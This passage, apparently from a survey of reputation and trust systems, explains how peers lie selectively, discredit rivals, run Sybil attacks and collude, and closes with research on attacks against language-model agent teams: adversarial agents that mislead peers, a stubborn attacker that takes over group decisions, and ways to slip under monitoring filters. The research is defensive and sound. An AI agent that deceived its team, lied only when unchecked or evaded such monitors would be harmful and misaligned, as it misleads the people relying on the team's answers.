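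Keeping separate trust scores by topic stops a peer from earning trust on easy subjects and using it to lie about a valuable one. Suppose a peer has given 50 honest verdicts on each of ten topics. With a single score, it could tell 501 lies on one topic before falling below 0.5, but with separate scores it could tell only 51. However, separate scores require about ten times as many checks for the learner to be as confident about every topic, and a peer caught lying on one topic keeps its good scores on the other nine. To reduce both problems, the learner can use the peer's overall score as the base rate for each topic, so that evidence from one topic still has some effect on the others.

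### Lies that look like ordinary errors

When a learner can't observe a peer's behaviour perfectly, the peer can lie at a rate that looks normal. *Dynamic Deception* (2013), a study of games in which one player has private information, notes that the informed player is tempted to use up its advantage gradually when monitoring is imperfect.

If good critics are usually wrong on 10% of items, a critic that could always be right can lie on 10% and have the same record as A. Even if it lies on 15%, the learner needs about 196 checks to be 95% confident that its accuracy is below 90%. As with D, the direction of the errors is more revealing than their rate. If honest errors are equally likely to help or hurt the critic, ten in a row would all help it by chance only about once in 1,000 times. A careful liar can disguise this pattern by adding a few errors against its own interest on items that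 matter little.

A peer that can tell when the learner is checking can lie only on unchecked items, so it doesn't need to disguise its lies. A team that scores its members during a warm-up and then fixes their weights is especially vulnerable to this, because every member knows when the checks have ended. The learner should instead check random items from the real work, choosing them after the peer has given its verdict.

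How many checks it needs depends on what the peer can gain. Let g be the gain from a lie that the learner misses, L the peer's loss if the learner catches it, and c the probability of a check. If a caught lie gains nothing, lying doesn't pay when

c ≥ g / (g + L)

With L = 19, the learner needs to check 5% of items to deter lies that gain 1 unit and 84% to deter lies that gain 100. Checking that many can take a lot of work because valuable items are often the hardest to check.

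An honest start helps an attacker little if the learner can verify ratings afterwards and every item matters equally. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, studied *camouflage attacks*, in which an adviser gives a fixed number of honest ratings and then only lies. They measured how much information the ratings still give a user who knows the attackers' strategy. If that user can also verify past ratings, camouflage removes at most one bit in total, however many ratings there are, because the user only has to find out whether the adviser is an attacker.

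The most harmful attackers in the analysis choose at random whether to lie, and they lie more than half the time from the start. Even these attackers can make ten ratings completely uninformative to the user only if at most one adviser in 1,024 is honest. The measure weights every rating equally, so it doesn't capture the harm from a peer that lies only about valuable items.

### Discrediting honest critics

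A peer can also gain influence by damaging the reputations of critics that might contradict it. In a *bad-mouthing* attack, it always gives negative reports about certain targets. Suppose the learner has seen critic A get 18 of 20 verdicts right, which gives A a score of 0.86, and a rival falsely reports that A got 20 others wrong. If the learner gives the report full weight, A's score falls to 0.45. If it discounts the report based on its belief of 0.67 in the rival, the 20 alleged errors count as about three, and A's score falls only to 0.76.

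A learner that scores peers by agreement is vulnerable even if nobody makes accusations. In the earlier example with three trainers, Anna called a step good, and the learner accepted her judgment over Ben's and Carl's because her score was much higher. If Anna was lying, the learner rewarded her for the lie and lowered Ben's and Carl's scores from 0.60 to 0.57 for telling the truth, so their feedback will count slightly less against her next lie.

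The learner can protect itself by requiring every complaint to identify a particular verdict and then checking that verdict. It could also ignore complaints and rely on its own experience, but it would miss true warnings. Kerr and Cohen think this is one reason selective cheats did so well against TRAVOS, whose buyers stop consulting others about a seller once they have enough experience of their own.

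### Caps on influence

A learner that can't predict when a trusted peer will lie can still limit the damage by capping that peer's weight. The table shows how often a panel of A and five independent critics like B is right, both in normal use and when A deliberately lies. Ties are broken at random.

| A's weight compared with one critic like B | Right in normal use | Right when A lies |
|---|---|---|
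| 5.4 times (log-odds, no cap) | 90% | 0% |
| 3 times | 88% | 21% |
| Equal | 77% | 51% |

The moderate cap has little downside but gives limited protection, since the other critics are weak. If they were stronger, the learner could cap A's weight with less downside.

The Influence Limiter, which Resnick and Sami designed for recommender systems, lets raters earn their influence. It measures whether each rating moved the system's prediction towards or away from the truth, and it restricts raters that haven't yet proved helpful. IGERT, a US research-training programme, reports that the method is provably robust against a limited number of false raters but may discard information from genuine ones. Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender that can withstand n false raters must, in the worst case, discard information proportional to about log n from each genuine rater. This minimum loss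 is about twice as large for a million false raters as for a thousand.

Christiano (2016) writes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious for protection. He proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do when users must decide whether to deal with one another. In the worst case, each user's loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction shrinks over time.

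## Many identities, newcomers and collusion

A trust score is attached to a name, and so far each name has stood for one peer. In an open system, one party can register many names, or drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one. Using many names at once is a *Sybil attack*, which Douceur described in 2002. He argued that only a central authority that vouches for identities can reliably prevent it. A system could instead require a party to solve a puzzle for each name, but a party with ten times the usual computing power could then run ten names. If the puzzles don't all have to be solved at the same time, the party can solve them one after another and run as many names as it likes.

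### How many copies it takes

Suppose the five critics from the first section judge a bad piece of work that D has no stake in. Each name gets one vote, and the system breaks ties at random. E registers extra names that all repeat its verdict.

| Names E controls | Probability that the panel rejects the bad work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.20 |

If E is wrong and the other four critics are right, E needs four names to tie the vote and five to win it, and with five E decides every vote. But A, B and C sometimes make mistakes too, so with only three names for E, the panel approves bad work more often than it rejects it.

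Trust scores help if an untested name starts with no influence. A learner that uses the beta score as the weight gives every new name a weight of 0.5. The four other critics have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.95, which add up to 3.2, so seven new names can outvote them even when all four are right. The log-odds weight of an untested name is zero, so new names have no effect until they have a record.

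However, an attacker can build many records with the work of one by judging a few dozen items honestly and submitting the same verdicts under every name. In the earlier testimony example, one witness could add less than four observations' worth of evidence, but 25 names with the same record would add more than 90. The learner can make this harder by giving each new name different items to judge.

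Copies do the most damage when the learner has no right answers and starts from the majority's answers instead, as in the earlier example of copying. If E holds five of the nine names, A agrees with the majority on only 26% of items, so the learner starts to invert A's verdicts even though A is accurate.

Separate peers who agree on a false verdict in advance have the same effect. An identity check won't expose them, but their shared mistakes might. Two independent critics who are each right 80% of the time should both be wrong on about 8 of 200 checked items, whereas two copies would share all 40 of their mistakes. Colluders who lie together on only a few items are much harder to spot, and honest critics may also share mistakes because some items are difficult.

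### Starting again under a new name

A peer whose score has fallen below a newcomer's can improve it by changing its name. If newcomers start at 0.5, no penalty can keep a peer's score below 0.5 for long. The learner also loses the chance to invert a hostile critic's verdicts, because E can return under a new name once it notices that its score of 0.2 has made it useful to the learner.

The learner can remove the benefit of a new name by treating newcomers badly. Suppose a critic earns 1 unit for every verdict that the learner uses, and a single lie would gain it 10 units. If newcomers start earning at once, the critic can lie, change its name and lose nothing. If the learner ignores a newcomer's first ten verdicts, the critic loses as much by changing its name as it gained from the lie. But an honest newcomer also misses out on 10 units, and the learner wastes ten honest verdicts. If a lie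 would gain 100 units, the waiting period has to be ten times as long.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a large population whose members meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers accept poor treatment from members with good reputations, and this keeps cooperation going. Friedman and Resnick call this arrangement paying dues. They prove that no other stable arrangement in the model can sustain significantly more cooperation.

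This result depends on the mistakes. Without them, the population could welcome every newcomer and threaten to stop cooperating altogether after the first betrayal. If the threat worked, nobody would betray anyone and newcomers would never suffer. But even a small rate of accidental betrayals would soon force the population to carry out the threat.

The community can charge an entry fee instead, which lets it trust newcomers immediately. The fee has to exceed what a cheat could gain before anyone notices, so it also keeps out honest people who expect to gain less than the fee from joining. Friedman and Resnick also consider free names that nobody can replace. An intermediary would issue one to each person, using encryption so it couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. It would still have to recognise when the same person applied twice, so this solution again needs the kind of authority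 Douceur described.

### When peers vouch for each other

When a learner has never dealt with a newcomer, it may ask which established peers trust the newcomer. The learner then needs to know how far to trust those peers, which may depend on what others think of them. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) solves this circular problem by calculating everyone's trust at the same time. The algorithm was designed for file-sharing networks, where some users uploaded fake or infected files.

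1. Each peer counts its good dealings with every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that its ratings of all the others add up to 1. Without this step, a malicious peer could give its friends ratings as high as it liked.
3. Every peer starts with an equal share of trust. In each round, it hands out its whole share in proportion to its ratings. Peer j's new share is therefore the sum, over all peers i, of (i's share) × (i's rating of j).
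4. The peers repeat step 3 until the shares stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose three peers, Nora, Omar and Pia, have dealt with one another. Nora's count is 3 for Omar and 1 for Pia, so her ratings are 0.75 and 0.25. Omar's count is 9 for Nora and 1 for Pia, so his ratings are 0.9 and 0.1. Pia's count is 3 for Nora and 1 for Omar, so her ratings are 0.75 and 0.25. Everyone starts with a third of the trust. In the first round, Nora receives 0.9 of Omar's third and 0.75 of Pia's, for a total of 0.55. After more rounds, the shares settle at 0.46 for Nora, 0.38 for Omar and 0.15 for Pia.

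Now Omar claims 81 good dealings with Pia, and Pia claims 27 with Omar. Each gives the other 90% of its trust and Nora 10%. Nora's share falls to 0.09, although nobody has complained about her and her own ratings haven't changed.

Kamvar and colleagues limit this effect with *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's designers. In each round, a fraction a of all trust goes directly to these peers, and only the rest follows the ratings:

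new share of j = (1 − a) × (trust that j receives through ratings) + a × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is j's share of the trust reserved for pre-trusted peers. If Nora is the only pre-trusted peer, her p is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

| | Honest ratings | Inflated ratings | Inflated, a = 0.2 | Inflated, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Omar | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Pia | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

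Even with a = 0.2, Omar and Pia hold nearly three quarters of the trust. They receive all the trust that Nora hands out and pass little of it back, because she has rated both of them positively and has nobody else to rate. If she had more bad dealings than good ones with each of them, the algorithm would send her trust to the pre-trusted peers, in this case herself. Omar and Pia would then have no trust, however much they praised each other.

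Extra names don't help Omar and Pia as long as the group as a whole still passes 10% of its trust to Nora. Their combined share stays at 0.74, divided among more names. This protection would disappear if the system spread the reserved trust equally over all peers, because every new name would then receive its own share.

Kamvar and colleagues report that the system greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of peers belonged to a malicious group. The system depends heavily on the choice of pre-trusted peers, and they warn that none of these peers may belong to such a group. They also assume that peers who provide good files will probably rate others honestly. A critic like D, which judges well except when its own interests are at stake, would gain trust from its good work and could pass that trust to a partner.

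The shares only compare peers with one another, so a learner can't treat them as accuracies. A peer with a share of 0.4 may be excellent or just less bad than the rest. Step 1 also makes a peer with a terrible record look the same as a stranger, so a learner can't use the shares to decide whose verdicts to invert.

### Why the score needs a trusted starting point

EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is *symmetric*, meaning its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the peers are. According to Traupman's summary of *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005), every symmetric reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks in theory.

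The attacker can copy the whole community by registering one new name for every member and having these names rate each other exactly as the real members do. The most trusted member then has a double under the attacker's control. A symmetric system has to give the two the same score because they occupy the same position in the same pattern of ratings. More data about who rated whom won't help, because the attacker can copy that too.

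An asymmetric system avoids this by measuring trust from a particular starting point, such as the learner itself. The attacker can copy the learner's position in the pattern, but the learner knows which position is its own. One such method treats each rating as a pipe with limited capacity and scores a peer by how much trust can flow to it from the learner. If honest peers' ratings of E add up to 3 and they haven't rated its other names, none of those names can score above 3, because all the trust that reaches them must pass through E.

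Each of those names could still score 3 when calculated separately. A learner that adds up votes therefore has to calculate a single flow to all voters at once, so that E's names share the 3 units. Honest newcomers whom nobody has rated get no trust under this method, which is another form of dues.

A trusted starting point isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In the EigenTrust example, Pia gained from inflated ratings even though Nora was pre-trusted, and Omar could have gained by praising a second name of his own. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found that an earlier impossibility result no longer holds under stricter definitions of how an attacker benefits, and proposed a minimal set of requirements for a reputation system to resist the most profitable Sybil attacks. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) looks for a system that tolerates Sybil attacks, and discusses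 the trade-off between resisting them, working in many settings and doing without a trusted party.

### The influence limiter

A learner that eventually finds out the right answers can limit the damage from Sybils even if honest peers are a minority. The Influence Limiter from the previous section, which Resnick and Sami presented in *The influence limiter* (2007), does this for a system that recommends items to a user. It takes the ratings in the order in which they arrive:

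1. The system's owner chooses a limit c on total damage and the number n of false names that the system should withstand. Every rater starts with an allowance of c/n.
2. When a rating arrives, the system calculates the new prediction it would make if it fully used the rating. It moves only part of the way there, by a fraction equal to the rater's allowance. If the allowance is 1 or more, it moves the whole way.
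3. The user later tries the item and rates it. The system compares the error of the prediction before the rating with the error of the full new prediction.
4. It multiplies this improvement by the fraction from step 2 and adds the result to the rater's allowance. If the rating made the prediction worse, the allowance shrinks.

Suppose c is 1, n is 100, and the system measures squared error. A new rater's allowance is then 0.01. The system gives an item a 0.5 chance of being good and would raise this to 0.9 if it fully used the new rating. With an allowance of 0.01, it moves only 1% of the way, to 0.504. If the item turns out to be good, fully using the rating would have reduced the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01, an improvement of 0.24, so the allowance rises by 0.01 × 0.24, to 0.0124. If the item is bad, fully using the rating would have increased the error from 0.25 to 0.81, so the allowance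 falls by 0.01 × 0.56, to 0.0044.

The allowance can't fall below zero because a rater can never do more damage than its current allowance. Over time, each rater can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good, and 100 false names together can do at most 1 unit of net harm, as much as one completely wrong prediction. A rater that has already improved the predictions by 3 units can later betray the user and do about 3 units of harm, but the user won't end up much worse off than if the rater had never joined.

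The system partly ignores what honest newcomers contribute until they earn full influence. If each of their ratings brings the same improvement of 0.24, this takes 22 ratings when n is 100, 43 when n is 10,000 and 65 when n is a million. Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that the total information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). Apart from a constant factor, this is no worse than the unavoidable loss described in the previous section.

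Lucky guessers make some loss unavoidable. If 1,000 names answer yes-or-no questions at random, about one will get its first 10 right. With a million names, about one will get its first 20 right. The system can't tell such a name from an informed rater, so it has to wait until the record is too long to be luck. If an attacker can create unlimited names, no record is long enough, and a system that resists the attack has to ignore honest raters too. A useful system therefore needs to limit the number of names or set a price for each one.

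The guarantee covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. An attacker can use a rating to mislead later raters or distort the system's later calculations, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open. Christiano's protocol from the previous section protects every group of honest users at the same time, even if the groups want incompatible things.

### Public ratings of AI agents

AI agents from different organisations have begun to trade services, and they need a way to judge agents they don't know. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for public registries where agents can register an identity, rate one another and request independent checks of their work. The registries are open to anyone and run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls.

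In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They counted about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Most agents were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and listed a service that others could use.

The software rejects a rating from an agent's own registered owner or operator, but the owner can get around this by opening a new account. The software also doesn't require proof that the reviewer has used the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task.

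Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagging reviewers whose funding went back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
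| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove that one party owns the accounts, since a company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers. *AgentValve* (2026) repeats these figures more cautiously, as signs of "candidate coordinated campaigns". But the reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion. The largest groups rated many agents in turn, giving the same scores and reusing the same labels. One reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

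The flagged ratings didn't always make agents look better. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these ratings may have been automated activity that wasn't meant to promote any particular agent. Xiong and colleagues couldn't show that anyone had lost money because of false ratings, and the sums involved were small. On Base, the median agent in their payment data had received $0.70.

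Blockchain records may also miss much of what agents do. The forum study *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* questions whether Ethereum's main network is representative, because high fees discourage people from recording activity there. That objection is weaker for Base, which had the highest share of flagged reviewers, because its fees are much lower.

The ratings are easy to manipulate, regardless of who wrote the existing ones, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and reviewers can enter almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if the registry limited ratings to 0–100, one extra rating of 100 would raise the typical agent's average to 90.

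The standard's designers warn that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks and expect other services to select trustworthy reviewers and combine their ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of reviewer reputation didn't yet exist. The registry for independent checks wasn't in use on any of the three blockchains either, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out for the same reason.

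Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded by the same source. A median alone would give little protection. The average rated agent on Base has about four ratings, so five false ones, costing less than two cents in total, would form a majority, as E's five names did. Limits based on funding would make an attack more expensive, but an attacker could fund its accounts separately. Xiong and colleagues therefore also want the cost of changing a score to rise with the value that depends on it, for example by making reviewers pay a deposit that they lose if a rating proves false.

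## Language-model teams that weight each other's advice

A learner can reduce the influence of a peer's rating by multiplying it by a small weight, but it can't do this with an argument, because a language model processes the argument together with the question.

A team can use a trust score in three ways. A program outside the models can combine their finished answers by a formula. A filter can withhold a message from the model it was meant for. Finally, the system can put the score in the prompt beside the message and instruct the receiving model to consider it. In this last case, the score is only a number in the prompt, and the model may not treat it as a weight.

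### When the advice is an argument

A language model can be persuaded by a peer's wrong argument. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini 40 hard science questions along with advice from four peers. One peer always argued for the right answer, and the other three made small errors that led to wrong ones. GPT-5 mini got 82.5% right on its own, 87.5% when it saw only the peers' answers, and 75% when it also saw their reasoning.

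The last two figures differ by only five questions, and another model, DeepSeek V3.2, did slightly better with the reasoning than without it. Still, GPT-5 mini did worse in the third test than it had alone, despite having more information, so it evidently couldn't always tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

Advice in these teams usually changes an agent's answer but not its parameters. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility system, agents read each other's messages and revise their answers, but their parameters stay fixed. The same is true of the teams that Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) train small classifiers to screen messages but don't train the agents. Only Zhou and colleagues train the model that receives the advice, and they do this only for small models,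 while their larger models just follow instructions.

These experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if a language model trained on its peers' verdicts, as the grid-world learner did, because training on bad feedback can affect every later answer, while a bad revision affects only one.

### Credit for past contributions

Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility scores, described in the first section, start at 0.5 and change after each question:

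new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade)

The judge's grade for the team's answer runs from −1 to 1, and η is the step size. If the agents don't talk to each other, the system can calculate their contributions as Shapley values, from game theory. It adds a member's answer to every subset of the others' answers, checks how much the grade changes each time, and takes a weighted average of the changes. This doesn't work after a discussion, because removing one member would have changed what the others said, so the judge, GPT-4o mini, instead reads the conversation and estimates each member's share of the responsibility. The agents never see these estimates, so they can't adapt to them.

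A worked example in the paper shows how much the agents' credibility scores depend on the judge. An agent that ended up right lost more credibility than one that was wrong throughout. The right answer was D, but the team answered C and got a grade of −1. Agent 4 had supported C for part of the discussion and finished on D. The judge gave it the largest share of the responsibility, 0.25, and its score fell from 0.4711 to 0.4688. Agent 5 had answered C from start to finish, but it got an average share, 0.20, and its score hardly changed.

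Agent 5 should also have lost credibility under the formula, but the published numbers fit a version that subtracts the average share from each contribution and uses a step size of about 0.1. Both versions score a member by how well the team did when it followed that member, which can differ from how often the member was right.

The main tests used teams of two honest agents and three adversaries. Credibility scores raised accuracy in nearly every combination of model, task and team structure, mostly by 5 to 26 percentage points compared with the same coordinating model without them, but lowered it by 7 points in one case. On multiple-choice mathematics, accuracy with the scores stayed at about 31% whether the team had one adversary or four, while the coordinator without them never exceeded 24%.

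Gains were smaller when the agents didn't talk and a program combined their answers using the scores as weights. The program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, took the weighted average, and chose the answer closest to that average. For teams of Llama 3.2 agents, this added 3.6 points on school mathematics problems and 2 points on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 8 and 15 points with discussion and a coordinating model. Discussion may create more errors for the scores to correct, because it lets adversaries mislead honest agents.

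On the school mathematics problems, a simple majority vote did better than the credibility scores, even though most of the agents were adversaries. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, perhaps because the honest agents persuaded them. The judge also made mistakes when assigning credit for long calculations, which sometimes gave adversaries too much weight.

A weak judge did much more damage. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the accuracy of their best team on these problems fell by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often accepted code that didn't work. A single agent solved 32% of the tasks before any discussion, but the credibility-weighted team solved only 16% or 12%, depending on its structure. The researchers acknowledge that it might be better to have a judge do the work itself if it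 is good enough to grade it.

The agents were small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, chosen partly because they are easy to mislead. Stronger models may gain less from weighting each other's advice.

### Trust from the message itself

A-Trust, a method from He and colleagues, judges each message separately, so it needs no record of the sender. It uses *attention*, the numbers that determine how strongly each earlier part of a text affects what a language model is processing now. A model calculates attention many times in parallel, in units called heads. The monitoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

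1. The monitor reads the task, the earlier conversation and the new message.
2. For each head, the system measures how much attention the end of the text pays to the words of the message. It averages the results over all layers, which leaves 32 numbers.
3. Six small classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
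4. If any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold, the system withholds the message.

To train the classifiers, He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 messages, each with at most one of these faults. The classifiers use logistic regression, a simple method that multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a fixed weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability.

Across four sets of tasks, three team structures and four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% and took almost 30 times as long. When there was no attack, A-Trust still flagged 7% to 10% of the messages on questions the team answered correctly.

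One attack rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes. In a team where every agent could talk to every other, the attack raised the error rate on physics questions from 39.6% to 68.3%. The filter brought it down to 47.9%, removing about 70% of the extra errors. Without an attack, the filter raised the error rate by 3 points, presumably because it withheld some useful messages.

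The classifier for factual errors is the weakest. At the best single threshold, it wrongly flags 33% of messages without factual errors, while the other five wrongly flag between 2% and 10%. The system therefore sends uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. This second check matters most for the most persuasive false messages, because a lie that is clear, relevant, consistent and well written has only a factual fault.

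The system also removes any agent if it has flagged more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 questions. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker and no honest agents. However, an attacker that lies in only half of its messages could stay in the team. If the filter catches 85% of the lies and wrongly flags 8% of the honest messages, it will flag only about 46% of that attacker's messages.

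He and colleagues discuss but do not test attackers that behave well at first. Their filter should have one advantage against such attackers, since a sender's good record doesn't help a bad message get through.

### Training a model to judge its peers

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether a model uses its peers' history at all. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to solve mathematics problems after reading two peers' arguments and seeing how both had answered five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model got 86.5% right, compared with 64.9% for a version trained without peers.

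The researchers then swapped the peers' roles for the final question, so that the peer with the perfect history was wrong. A model that relied on the history would have followed that peer and failed. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, so the model had mostly ignored the history and chosen between the peers' arguments.

When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, well below what the model could achieve without peers. For a version that saw only the peers' answers, accuracy fell from 73% to 5.4%. Because one peer was always reliable during training, it had learned to choose between its peers instead of solving the problem.

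Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task in two:

1. The model sees only the history. It describes how reliable each peer has been and names the most reliable one.
2. The model sees this description, the new question and the peers' responses, but not the history itself. It then gives its answer.

During training, the model earns one reward for naming the right peer in the first stage and another for a correct answer in the second. The stages need to be separate. When the model was given only its peers' answers, adding the first reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy from 73% to 62.2%, because the model based its choice of reliable peer on the current answers. With two stages, accuracy reached 81.1%. It reached 100% when the model was also given the peers' reasoning, but one peer was always right in this test, so a model could get a perfect score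 by copying that peer.

In the paper's definition, the history contains earlier questions and each peer's answers but not the right answers, so the model must infer which peers were right. The training, however, requires someone to know which peer is reliable.

In the main evaluation, one of the four peers was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 40 science questions from GPQA. All models except those working alone saw the peers' reasoning.

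| Model | MMLU-Pro: alone | Peers, no history | Two stages | GPQA: alone | Peers, no history | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B (trained) | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
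| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The two-stage method beat advice without history in every row, but one GPQA question is worth 2.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also beat the untrained 30-billion-parameter model when the larger one had no history. This result was less consistent when the peers were ordinary models of different strengths instead of deliberate deceivers.

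A model that has learned to use history is more easily misled by a peer it has come to trust. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the role swap with the two-stage method, the accuracy of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell by more than 40%. They warn that such a system may rely too much on a peer that later fails or comes under an attacker's control.

### How one stubborn agent moves a team

An attacker can influence a group without a good track record if it is persistent enough. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini describes an open network where several companies' agents work together. One company might configure its agent to push the group's decision in a particular direction. The agent could do this by repeatedly arguing for its position in ordinary messages, without breaking into anything.

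To analyse this, Abedini and colleagues use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which two social scientists published in 1990 to describe how people's opinions change in groups. An agent's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After every round of discussion, it becomes

new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × average of neighbours' beliefs]

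Each neighbour has a weight w in the average, and the weights add up to 1. The number γ measures how strongly an agent holds on to its initial belief, and α measures how slowly it changes its current belief.

Suppose the honest agents have no lasting attachment to their initial beliefs (γ = 0) and always give some weight to their neighbours (α below 1). If one agent never changes its mind, every honest agent connected to it, directly or through others, eventually adopts its belief. Agent 3's takeover in the section on value estimates works the same way, with rewards in place of beliefs. In both cases, the attacker's weight affects only the speed of the takeover.

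If the honest agents keep some attachment to their initial beliefs, they stop partway. How far they move depends on their susceptibility to their peers:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, ψ is 0.82. The table shows how far, on average, the honest agents in a team of six would then move towards the attacker. The last column shows the attack success that Abedini and colleagues measured with real language models. In a star network, all messages pass through one central agent, called the hub, and the other agents are called leaves.

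| Attacker's position | Shift if its weight is 0.2 | Shift if its weight is 0.05 | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 82% | 82% | 0.65 |
| Any agent in a complete network | 47% | 18% | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 30% | 10% | 0.24 |

The shifts are illustrations, not predictions for these models, so only their order is comparable. Lowering the attacker's weight doesn't help when the attacker is the hub, because a leaf hears only from the hub and so gives it all its peer weight. The leaf would have to rely more on its own belief.

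Abedini and colleagues count the team as taken over when the attacker's initial belief makes up more than half of the whole team's average. For N agents in a complete network, this happens when

w > ((N − 2) / N) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ)

In the example, a weight of 0.15 is enough, but a leaf would need 0.31. In a very large team these thresholds rise to 0.22 and 0.49, which is one reason adding honest agents helps. A hub of any weight takes over a team of six whenever ψ exceeds 0.4.

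The experiments used six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B. The agents answered 100 questions from each of two datasets: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and ToolBench, which tests the choice of a suitable software tool for a request. Every agent first answered alone, then exchanged messages with its neighbours for ten rounds and reported its beliefs in each round. The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it.

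To measure attack success, the researchers took the questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker and counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. The figures of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 are averages over all six models, both datasets and several personalities that the researchers gave the honest agents.

The researchers fitted the equation to the agents' reported beliefs afterwards; the agents never calculated it themselves. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in those beliefs, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Those later rounds were easier to predict because beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds.

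Attack success generally fell as teams grew from four agents to eight. It also fell when the honest agents were instructed to be more persuasive or more stubborn, although Ministral, the smallest model, remained highly vulnerable. But stubborn agents also resist teammates who are right, so Abedini and colleagues looked for a way to lower only the attacker's weight.

### The warm-up experiment

The defence relies on an owner who holds the right answers to some questions and gives each agent a trust score. When an agent receives a message, its prompt shows the sender's score beside the message. The prompt instructs the agent to rank its peers by trust, add up the trust scores behind each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total instead of following the simple majority.

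The researchers tried three ways to set the scores:

- **Warm-up:** Each agent answers ten questions before the real work begins. Its score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% right gives 0.64. The score then never changes.
- **Random checks:** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks its first answer on a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the score gradually.
- **Both:** The warm-up sets the initial score, and random checks adjust it afterwards.

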